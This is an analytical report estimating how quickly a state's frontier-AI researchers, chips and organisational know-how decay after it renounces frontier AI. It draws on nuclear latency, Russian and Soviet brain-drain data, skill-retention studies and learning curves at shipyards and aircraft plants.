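# How fast a state's AI talent, chips, know-how and data decay after it gives up frontier AI

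## What a state keeps when it gives up frontier AI, and how loss is measured

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its day, such as the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, together with the work of training it. A state gives up frontier AI when it commits, usually in an agreement with other states, to stop that work. It does not lose the ability to do the work on the day the commitment takes effect, because its researchers still live in the country, its chips are still in their data centres and its files are still on disk. How long these last affects how long the state could still change its mind and how much warning its partners would have if it did.

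No state with a leading AI developer has yet given up frontier AI, so nobody has observed the decline. Some of the evidence comes from the AI industry, though it is growing fast, and some comes by analogy from aircraft factories and weapons laboratories. Assumptions fill many of the remaining gaps.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well on its training data. Researchers decide what to try, engineers keep the machines working together, and specialised chips do the calculations.

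Spending gives a first idea of the relative weight of talent and chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimates the development cost of four models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Excluding equity pay, the staff portion drops to 19–33%.

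In later accounts, chips make up a larger share of spending. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using their stock-market filings. Staff accounted for 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research computing, and 28% of Z.ai's. Rougher figures from press reports suggest that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent about $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion total on research computing, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else that was not computing. An input's share of spending doesn't measure how hard it is to replace. Energy, for example, is a small part of the budget, but every training run needs it.

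Chips are the most visible input. Analysts count them in equivalents of the H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia. In mid-2026 the largest known AI data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts and its capital cost at $35 billion.

Data is an input too: text, code, images and recordings, and increasingly synthetic data, which developers generate with other models.

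Know-how is harder to see, but the budgets do show what it costs to acquire. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on all research computing with what they spent on the final runs that produced their released models. The final runs took 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, tests of ideas and models that never came out. In other words, most of the money went on finding out what to do. (The shares measure spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, so the gap in actual calculation is probably smaller.)

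Some of what a developer learns this way ends up in papers, code and experiment logs, and some stays with the people who learned it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes this distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. In Carrigan's example, Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information but still wrecked centrifuges until they found out that the assemblers needed gloves.

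A state that gives up frontier AI starts with its people, its chips, the buildings and power supply the chips need, its data, and its explicit and tacit knowledge. Some of the explicit knowledge is public and some is in private files. Unless the agreement forbids it, the state also keeps the weights of models it has already trained, which it can store and copy like any other file.

### Latent capability

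Latent capability is the ability to build something one does not have, using people, equipment and knowledge one already has. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where the standard example is Japan. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large civilian nuclear industry and, at the end of 2025, had about 44.4 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent fuel, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, safeguards all nuclear material in the country and found no sign of diversion from peaceful use in 2025.

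A state can be latent, meaning it has the means to build weapons, without intending to build them. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists Japan, Argentina, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands as latent states that do not intend to build weapons. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that the leaders of Japan and South Korea have held back from the preliminary steps that would turn latency into active hedging, which is deliberate preparation to make a later weapons programme easier.

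Nuclear analysts measure latency in time. According to RSIS, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 enriched to 90%, given its declared stock and enrichment plants. The AI counterpart is reconstitution time, which runs from the decision to resume until the state has a model at a stated level. Reconstitution time is harder to estimate because breakout time depends on one material that inspectors can weigh, and frontier AI has no such material, although chips come closest.

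Plutonium also lasts in storage. At Japan's reprocessing and fuel-fabrication plants, radioactive decay removed 2.3 kilograms in 2025 from a stock of about 7.7 tonnes, or 0.03%. Stored model weights may last about as well, but AI talent and chips decay faster.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) apply the idea to AI in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in May on Lawfare, a site on law and national security. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would take $300 billion and a decade. But they also argue that if Europe simply adopts foreign models, it has no fallback when a supplier or a foreign government cuts it off. They propose "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, which Europe would maintain through standing investment in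 people, computing, data and open models.

The comparison with renunciation is useful but limited. Europe would be building up to latency, and its engineers would stay in practice by adapting models in peacetime. A state that renounces frontier AI starts with frontier capability, and it may have promised to give up the adaptation work that would keep its engineers in practice.

### Absolute loss, relative loss and loss of access

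Absolute loss is a fall in the input itself, as when an engineer emigrates or a chip burns out.

Relative loss occurs when an input stays the same while others get better ones, as when a chip runs exactly as it did on the day of purchase but buyers elsewhere install better chips. To spread the cost of hardware over its useful life, Cottier and colleagues estimated how quickly chips lose value in this way. Based on how fast new chips improved in performance for the same price, they put the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves about 72% of the value after one year. They ignored breakdowns because the effect seemed small compared with hardware progress. If anything, their rate is too low, because it leaves out the one-off gains from newer, less precise number formats.

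Loss of access means that the input still exists but the state can no longer use it. Rented computing is the obvious example. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

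A state's supplier may also be subject to a foreign government. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Less than a fifth is left for all other countries, so a developer in most of them probably depends on machines abroad. Similarly, most of Japan's plutonium is held abroad, with 34.5 of its 44.4 tonnes in Britain and France.

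Loss of access is worth keeping apart from the other two because it can happen overnight, and a supplier can reverse it just as quickly.

### Decay rates and half-lives

Suppose an input loses the same share of whatever is left in each year. The amount left after t years is then

S(t) = S0·e^(−dt)

where S0 is the amount at the start, e is the constant 2.718… and d is the decay rate. The half-life, the time until half is gone, follows from setting S(t) to half of S0:

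half-life = ln 2 / d ≈ 0.693 / d

Take a state that loses 10% of its frontier researchers a year. After one year 90% remain, so e^(−d) = 0.9 and d = 0.105. The half-life is 0.693 / 0.105, or about 6.6 years. (Putting 0.10 straight into the formula gives 6.9 years. The shortcut does little harm at low rates and a lot at high ones.)

| Share lost per year | Decay rate d | Half-life | Left after five years |
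|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 13.5 years | 77% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 years | 59% |
| 20% | 0.223 | 3.1 years | 33% |
| 40% | 0.511 | 1.4 years | 8% |

The same formula also describes relative loss. The chip depreciation rate in Cottier and colleagues corresponds to d = 0.32, a half-life of a little over two years.

When a state loses researchers for several separate reasons, the rates of loss add. Suppose researchers emigrate at a rate of 0.04 a year, retire at 0.03 and move to unrelated work at 0.05 (invented figures). The fastest of these alone would take 14 years to halve the workforce, but together they make d = 0.12 and halve it in 5.8 years. Stopping emigration entirely would lower d to 0.08 and lengthen the half-life to 8.7 years, but only if the people who would have emigrated stayed in the field at home.

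The constant rate is a simplification, and probably a bad one when applied to people. They often leave in a burst at the start, when projects close and employers elsewhere are hiring. If 30% of researchers left in the first three months and 5% a year after that, 55% would remain after five years. An analyst with only that number would infer a steady loss of about 11% a year and estimate that 89% remained after the first year, when the true figure would be 67%. This error matters most for a state that wants to return early.

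### Today's level or tomorrow's frontier

Whether what remains is enough depends on what the state wants to build when it returns. It might want a model as good as the best one when it stopped, which is a fixed target, or it might want to match the best developers when it returns, which gets harder as they improve their models.

A fixed level of AI performance tends to get easier to reach over time. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. This is the price of using models, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of training them. Denain and Wu give a more direct reason, which is that developers behind the frontier can skip much of the expensive experimentation by learning from publications and rumours, training on the output of leading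 models, or simply knowing that something is possible. If that is right, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not clearly do so, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question.

Meanwhile, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates. Spending has also grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

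Suppose a state has enough chips to train today's best model in three months, and it keeps them all. Two years later, it could still train a model of that level in three months, or faster with better methods. But if the trend held, a model at the new frontier would need 25 times as much computation. Training it on the same chips would take more than six years, and by then the frontier would have moved again.

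In the formula, the target's growth rate, g, adds to the decay rate, d, so the remainder shrinks at d + g relative to the target. If the target grows fivefold a year, g is 1.61, and the share of a frontier run's requirement that the chips can meet halves about every five months, even if none of them fail. If the chips also fail at a rate of 0.05 a year, again an assumed figure, that half-life shortens by only about five days. Against the fixed target, those failures are the only loss, and the half-life is 14 years.

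Relative loss has no single rate, so any half-life quoted for chips should come with the benchmark used. The same idle chips lose half their value in 26 months at Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate. They fall by half in nine months relative to the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter, which Epoch AI finds is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Relative to the largest single data centre, they fall by half in seven months, because Epoch AI finds that record doubling every seven months.

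All these growth rates reflect a race among the leading developers. If an agreement bound them all, g would drop, perhaps close to zero, and the two targets would be nearly the same. A state that stopped alone would face something like the full rate. Ward-Jackson and McBride's "good enough" model falls somewhere between the two targets, depending on its use. Keeping public services running is close to a fixed target, but the target moves if the model has to compete with a rival's newest system.

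If a state wants only to regain its old level of AI capability, the chips it kept may well be enough for years. The main doubt is whether it will still have enough people who know how to use them.

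## Researchers: emigration, new jobs and fading skill

A state can lose the use of a frontier researcher who moves abroad, takes other work at home, or gets out of practice. It would have to persuade an emigrant to come back, perhaps from a better-paid job. It could more easily rehire someone who had gone into banking, and a researcher who was merely rusty might need only a few months to catch up.

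### Emigration in ordinary times

The best figure for how many AI researchers leave a country in ordinary times comes from the Carnegie Endowment paper *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 people who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 worked for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

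A loss of 13% in six years means that e^(−6d) = 0.87, so the decay rate d is about 0.023, or 2.3% a year, which gives a half-life of about 30 years. The sample is small and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 3.9% a year.

Even so, the rate is low for that period. Most of the 100 stayed even though the US government restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students altogether, prosecutors indicted a series of Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed, the pandemic cut most flights between the two countries, and Chinese companies began to offer AI work close to the American level.

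They had good reason to stay, because they could already do frontier work, or something near it, where they were. Of the 87, 40 are professors and 41 work for American companies, with more than half of those 41 at seven of the largest technology firms. Giving up frontier AI would remove that reason at once for the company researchers, and for the professors to an extent that depends on what research the agreement still allows. For a state that has given it up, 2.3% a year is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

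However, these people had already emigrated once and had a home country to return to, so they were probably more mobile than researchers who grew up in the United States. This changes the estimate little for the United States, because only 31% of the sample's US-based researchers had taken their first degree there. A state that trains most of its own researchers would presumably have a lower baseline rate of emigration.

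A headcount also gives little information about which researchers leave. One of the ten who returned to China, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Another also founded a start-up, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

### Emigration after a shock

Departures from Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 are one measure of how fast technical people can leave when conditions change suddenly. Many programmers list their location on GitHub, the largest website for collaborating on open-source software. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) tracked 15,543 highly active developers whose profiles listed a location in Russia in February 2021, checking the same profiles again in June and November 2022.

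By June, 7.4% of the Russian developers listed a new country. By November, after Russia began calling up reservists, 11.1% did, compared with 2.8% of developers in ten nearby countries outside the war. Another 13.2% of the Russians had deleted their location or entered an invalid one, such as the moon, compared with 2.4% in the other countries. Some of them had probably left and others were probably hiding that they had stayed, but Wachs could not tell which.

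The excess over the neighbouring countries is therefore between about 8% and 19% of developers. The lower figure counts only those who named a new country, while the higher one assumes that everyone in the excess who hid a location had also left. Most of the moves probably took place in the eight and a half months after the invasion, but some may be older because the first snapshot dates from a year before the war. Nobody verifies GitHub locations, and a freelancer in Moscow had a commercial reason to claim to live elsewhere.

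The developers who left had been more active than those who stayed. They made up 11.1% of the group but had made 14% of its code contributions in 2019 and 2020, and they accounted for about a fifth of its collaborations with developers abroad. On average they had worked with 3.6 other Russian developers, compared with 1.4 for those who stayed.

Russian scholars seem to have emigrated much less than programmers. *Russian Scholars Emigrating at Rate as High as in First Post-Soviet Years* (Goble, 2025) reports a study by Moscow's Higher School of Economics that put the loss at about 0.8% of researchers. AI researchers are probably more like the programmers, because they can find work almost anywhere and foreign companies compete to hire them.

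War and the fear of conscription are stronger reasons to leave than an arms-control agreement would be. But most of the Russian programmers could have kept programming at home, while researchers in a state that had given up frontier AI could not continue their work there.

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, a longer and better-studied case, lifted restrictions on emigration and disrupted science funding at about the same time. *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2014) found that nearly 10% of active Soviet mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after 1992. *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?* (Ganguli, 2014) cites census estimates that close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers went to the United States in the 1990s. Arrivals jumped early in the decade and continued for several years.

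The outflow eventually slowed. A newspaper column, Dawn's *How Russia lost its math minds to the West*, describes a group of mathematicians, about 70% of whom had Russian affiliations in 1994. The share fell to about 50% during the 1990s and then levelled off.

As in 2022, the people who left differed from those who stayed. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had been publishing in the top Soviet journals. The emigrants were younger and more productive.

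Departures don't always hurt the researchers who stay. Borjas and Doran found that when emigration from a mathematical speciality rose by 10 percentage points, the mathematicians who remained in it published about 7% more, which they attribute to weaker competition. But among the 5% of mathematicians with the best collaborators, publications fell by 8% for every 10% of their collaborators who emigrated. Frontier AI depends heavily on strong researchers working together, so this second finding may be the better guide.

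### Staying at home in other work

Emigrants were only a small share of the researchers Soviet science lost. According to Russian statistics cited in the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), the number of research and development specialists in the former Soviet Union fell by 44% between 1989 and 1993. Russian institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991, and slightly over 2,000 people a year emigrated from the country's science sector. *International scientific migrations* puts emigration at about 5% of the total outflow from Russian science, and reports that only 20–40% of those who went abroad found scientific jobs there.

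Several institute directors told the council that many of their best people had left for non-technical jobs in Russian business. Younger scientists were more likely to make this move, and the average age of scientists at several institutes rose above 50. The council judged that these moves had harmed Russian science more than emigration had.

The Soviet figures come from an economic collapse and a science sector that the council thought too large for the country to support. A state that gives up frontier AI might be rich, and it could pay its researchers to do related work. Money helped keep researchers even in Russia. The nuclear weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, which suffered smaller cuts than most civilian institutes, shrank from about 25,000 staff to 20,000 between the 1980s and the mid-1990s. George Soros funded grants for over 28,000 Soviet scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli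 2017) compared scientists on either side of the eligibility threshold and found that the grants more than doubled publications among those near it and led significantly more of them to stay in science.

A few AI companies have given up training their own leading models. They did so for commercial reasons, and far fewer people were involved than in the Soviet case, but their staff had the relevant skills.

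Inflection, an American start-up with about 70 employees, trained the large language models behind its chatbot, Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Microsoft also agreed to pay $650 million, largely to license Inflection's software, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that hiring a team could count as a merger. It reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps developing it, so the development team is the core of the business. Inflection still owned its software, but Microsoft agreed that Inflection's former engineers would provide it with technical support for a transition period.

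Character.AI, another chatbot company, lost fewer people. In August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, went to Google with part of the research team (Goldman 2024, *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign*). *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 researchers went with them, out of roughly 130 employees. Most of the others stayed to work on the product, The Decoder reported. The company stopped developing its own models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. It had lost about a quarter of its staff, but probably a much larger share of those who knew how to train a model.

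Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, founded the Beijing company 01.AI in 2023 to build frontier models, and it has since moved into data infrastructure for businesses, according to The Next Web. What happened at the company is partly disputed. According to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, relayed by TechNode (2025), 01.AI laid off its infrastructure team and its whole pre-training team in mid-December 2024, and both teams had offers from Alibaba by the end of the month. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model.

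Lee denied that the company was selling the teams, as Wu and Lu (2025) reported for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. But KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* attributes much the same timetable to Lee, who called the change a reassignment and said the model-training staff had joined a laboratory run jointly with Alibaba Cloud. The two accounts differ more on what to call the move than on how long it took, which was about two weeks.

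Aleph Alpha, a German company that some had seen as a European rival to OpenAI, withdrew more slowly. In 2024 it turned from large language models to software and consulting. According to The Decoder, its chief executive told Bloomberg the reason was that a European language model was not enough of a business. No count of departures has come to light, but at least some of the researchers kept using their skills, since the company presented a new model architecture in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In April 2026 the Canadian model developer Cohere announced a deal with Aleph Alpha that Fortune (2026) calls a strategic partnership and The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* calls an acquisition. Aleph Alpha and its founder had parted ways by then.

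At Inflection, Character.AI and 01.AI, the key people left or were offered jobs elsewhere within weeks. Nearly all the known moves were to another AI developer, often in the same country. When a state gives up frontier AI, its other developers stop too, so the same people would have to go abroad or find other work. The company cases are good evidence of how quickly researchers in demand find a new employer, but poor evidence of how many would emigrate rather than change work.

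Departures are also common at developers that are still building frontier AI. The British firm Zeki Data tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using public information that may undercount them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's figures for DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

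A lab's departure rate can be estimated from its headcount growth and its ratio of hires to exits. If staff numbers grow at a continuous rate G, and r people arrive for each one who leaves, the departure rate is G / (r − 1). Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. The 2025 ratios of hires to exits were 22 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, respectively. These figures imply that Anthropic loses about 4% of such staff a year and OpenAI about 13%. Both results are rough because the growth figures cover a longer period than the ratios.

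Zeki also followed the team behind AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It counts 29 named authors on the 2021 paper, 13 of whom have left. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the authors within the preceding year, some to its Gemini models and some to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Reassembling the original team would therefore mean moving people back from other projects as well as rehiring those who left.

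Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including money, low morale and the shift from open-ended research to products. If a change of research direction can drive people out of DeepMind, a ban on the research would presumably drive out more.

### Skill without practice

Researchers who stay in the country but leave the field may gradually lose skills they no longer use. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI research, but psychologists have measured it for many other tasks. The usual reference is a 1998 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes its design and results.

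Arthur and colleagues collected 189 results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, went without practice for a known time and were tested again. They expressed each change in standard deviations. A change of −1 takes someone who finished training in the middle of the group down to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training. They broke down 178 of the results by the length of the gap.

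| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 1 year | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses vary irregularly from row to row, probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks. Across all the results, longer gaps were associated with larger losses (correlation −0.51). But half of the results cover gaps of a week or less, and the last row is based on only three results, for which Tatel's text gives a slightly larger loss of −1.40. Although the meta-analysis is strong evidence that people forget, its evidence on how much they forget over several years is weak.

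Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (−1.02 against −0.33). Both results look unfavourable for research, which is mental work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

Tatel's own analysis covers far more studies. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed. However, the analysis covers only skills with a physical component, such as surgery, sport and typing.

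If a half-life of six months applied directly to AI researchers, a state would lose most of their skill within a year. There are several reasons to think the true half-life is much longer.

Many of the people in these studies were beginners who had just finished a short course, whereas a frontier researcher has years of practice. Few researchers would stop all related work, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had even occasional chances to use a skill. Complicated tasks may also last better. A meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear link with the length of the gap. Tatel reports from the same work that tasks with many separate steps lost 0.26, against 0.50 for tasks with few. (Tasks that demanded close coordination of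 the steps went the other way.)

Relearning is also faster than learning. In one of the earliest experiments, a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Swift and the other early experimenters had lost some of their skill, but they recovered it in less time than they had taken to acquire it. For a state that wants to resume frontier AI, how quickly its researchers recover their skill matters more than how well they perform on their first day back.

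These tests compare people only with their own earlier performance. A researcher who stopped for three years and forgot nothing would still fall behind those who kept working, having missed three years of other people's discoveries. The tests also don't cover judgement about which experiments are worth running, which may be the hardest part of a researcher's skill to replace.

Experienced researchers who had done no related work for a year would probably need weeks or a few months to recover their old level, though this is an assumption that no study confirms. Those who had kept working with small models would need much less time.

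### How many people a state might lose in a year

The losses of people are easier to compare as yearly rates.

| Group | What happened | Loss per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin AI researchers in the US, 2019–2025 | 13% left the country | 2.3% | 30 years |
| AlphaFold2 authors, 2021–2026 | 45% left DeepMind | 11% | 5.9 years |
| Russian developers, 2022 | 8% more than in nearby countries named a new country | 12% | 5.6 years |
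| Soviet research and development specialists, 1989–1993 | 44% fall in numbers | 13% | 4.8 years |
| Russian developers, 2022, with hidden locations | 19% more than in nearby countries moved or hid their location | 26% | 2.3 years |

The evidence is therefore consistent with annual rates from about 2% to about 26%. The Russian rates probably overstate what would happen over a longer period, because they are based on the assumption that all the excess moves came after the invasion and are scaled up from eight and a half months to a year.

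For a state that stops alone while foreign developers are still hiring, the upper half of the range seems more likely, at least in the first year. Suppose researchers emigrate as fast as the Russian developers who named a new country (a decay rate of 0.12 a year) and leave for other work as fast as the Soviet specialists did (about 0.14, excluding emigrants). The combined rate is 0.26, which means a loss of 23% a year and a half-life of 2.7 years. At the growth rates Zeki reports, the largest foreign laboratories could absorb many of the emigrants if host governments let them in. That is not certain, as BCG (2026) found that cross-border moves by AI specialists fell by 12% in 2025.

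If all the leading states stopped together, researchers would have no frontier laboratory abroad to join. Most of the loss would then come from researchers changing jobs at home, and a state could probably keep that loss well below the Soviet rate by funding related research.

New graduates would fill some of the gaps, but their number might shrink too. Ganguli found in *Scientific Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation* that where Soviet scientists emigrated, fewer people went on to earn doctorates. Students from abroad may be the first to stop coming. In the Carnegie data, most of the Chinese researchers already in the United States stayed, but more of the next generation seem to have remained in China. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled researchers at US institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%.

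Graduates also lack experience. After 2022, Russia.Post reports, young scientists quickly took the places of those who had left Russia. One felt lucky because her mentor had emigrated and left her two large grants. Official figures showed the number of scientific workers growing. But Wachs cites research on Germany which found that the emigration and wartime deaths of academics reduced local research output for decades, while places that had lost only buildings recovered sooner.

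The problem would be worse in frontier AI, because graduates could no longer learn by working on a frontier model. If a state lost 15% of its experienced researchers a year and replaced each with a graduate, its headcount would not change, but after five years only 44% of its researchers would have worked on a frontier model, and after ten years only 20%.

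## How factories and weapons laboratories lose practical know-how

An organisation may get worse at its work when experienced people leave. Economists call this organisational forgetting, the loss over time of what an organisation has learned from doing its work. They have measured it mainly in factories, where output is easy to count and managers record the hours spent on each unit. The evidence for laboratories is mostly interviews and histories, and much of it comes from nuclear weapons programmes.

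### Experience as a shrinking stock

Studies of forgetting start from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labour, material and overhead as a factory built more of them, and engineers came to expect a saving of about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. In this original version, experience is the number of units ever built, so it can never fall, and a plane built twenty years ago counts as much as one built last month.

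In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple proposed a version in which experience wears away. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, applies it to airliners. If f is the share of experience lost each month and q is the number of units built in the month, then

E(next month) = (1 − f) · E(this month) + q

L = A · E^(−b)

E is the stock of experience, measured in units of output. L is the labour needed to make one more unit, A is the labour needed when experience is one unit, and b measures how strongly experience reduces labour. Benkard estimates b at about 0.63, so doubling experience cuts the labour per plane by about 35%.

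If production stops, q is zero and experience decays at a constant rate, with a half-life like any other input. If production continues at a steady pace, experience levels off at q / f, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. If a factory builds 20 planes a year and loses 4% of its experience a month, its experience levels off at about 42 planes' worth, even if it has built 250.

By the same calculation, if this factory cut its output to a tenth instead of closing, its experience would fall towards a tenth of the old level. After five years it would still have 18%, twice the 9% it would have kept after closing. A state that gave up frontier AI but kept a small research programme might benefit in the same way, provided that work on small models taught its researchers things that also applied to large ones.

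### Measured rates in ships and aircraft

The first estimates of how fast organisations lose know-how came from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that the yards lost about 15–25% of their knowledge a month, according to a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep between 3% and 14% of its knowledge after a year. The blogger kingcnut quotes Hidalgo's summary in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

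Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records in the US National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships. The new estimated rates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rates as 3–6% a month, a less sceptical reading because the range excludes zero. It is safer to treat that range as a possible loss than as an established one.

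Earlier work on the same ships suggests why the first estimates of forgetting may have been too high. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that the estimated speed of learning changed once the calculation included investment in equipment, and that the yards had achieved part of their gain at the expense of quality. Equipment and quality can probably distort estimates of forgetting too.

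The aircraft evidence is more detailed because Lockheed recorded the labour that went into almost every one of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect than it would be under steady production. Labour per plane fell to 226,000 hours for plane 112, about a sixth of what the first plane had needed, then rose to a second peak with plane 181 in March 1980.

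An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well, but it cannot produce a rise. Allowing experience to decay let Benkard explain about three-quarters of the variation the ordinary curve had left unexplained. The estimated monthly loss was 4.8% if experience with one version of the plane counted fully towards the others, and 4.0% if it did not. In the second case, only about 70% of the experience carried over to a shorter version, even though the same company built it in the same plants. A returning AI developer would find that a similar share of its experience did not carry over, and perhaps a larger share, because it would want to build something newer than the last model it trained.

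| Case | Loss per month | Half-life | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate, high | 25% | 2.4 months | 3% | almost nothing |
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate, low | 15% | 4.3 months | 14% | under 0.01% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate as Hidalgo gives it, high | 6% | 11 months | 48% | 2% |
| L-1011 airliner | 4% | 17 months | 61% | 9% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate as Hidalgo gives it, low | 3% | 23 months | 69% | 16% |
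| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate if there was no forgetting | 0% | none | 100% | 100% |

A factory loses ability more slowly than it loses experience. If it stopped for a year and lost 4% of its experience a month, it would keep 61% of that experience and, by the second equation, need 36% more labour for its next plane. After five years it would need 4.7 times as much labour, not far short of the sixfold gap between Lockheed's first plane and its best. However, Lockheed never stopped for even one year, so these estimates go well beyond the data behind the equation.

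Benkard points out that Lockheed could lose experience without any individual worker forgetting anything. Its contract with the machinists' union let senior workers claim vacant posts, and each move opened another vacancy, so one opening could shift as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Layoffs had a similar effect, because senior workers displaced junior ones.

### Was it forgetting at all?

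Three economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, think that other problems explain most of the rise in Lockheed's costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked for McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of its rival airliner, the MD-80. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that the three first looked at costs around strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike and then quickly returned to their usual level.

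They then built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, since airlines with grounded planes sometimes demanded parts from unfinished ones. The model closely matched actual costs without including any organisational forgetting. Lockheed's records of parts shortages were unavailable, so the economists used a substitute measure for the L-1011. Forgetting again became less important, but it did not disappear. Watkins similarly re-examined production data for land weapons in *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies* and could not confirm that knowledge depreciates.

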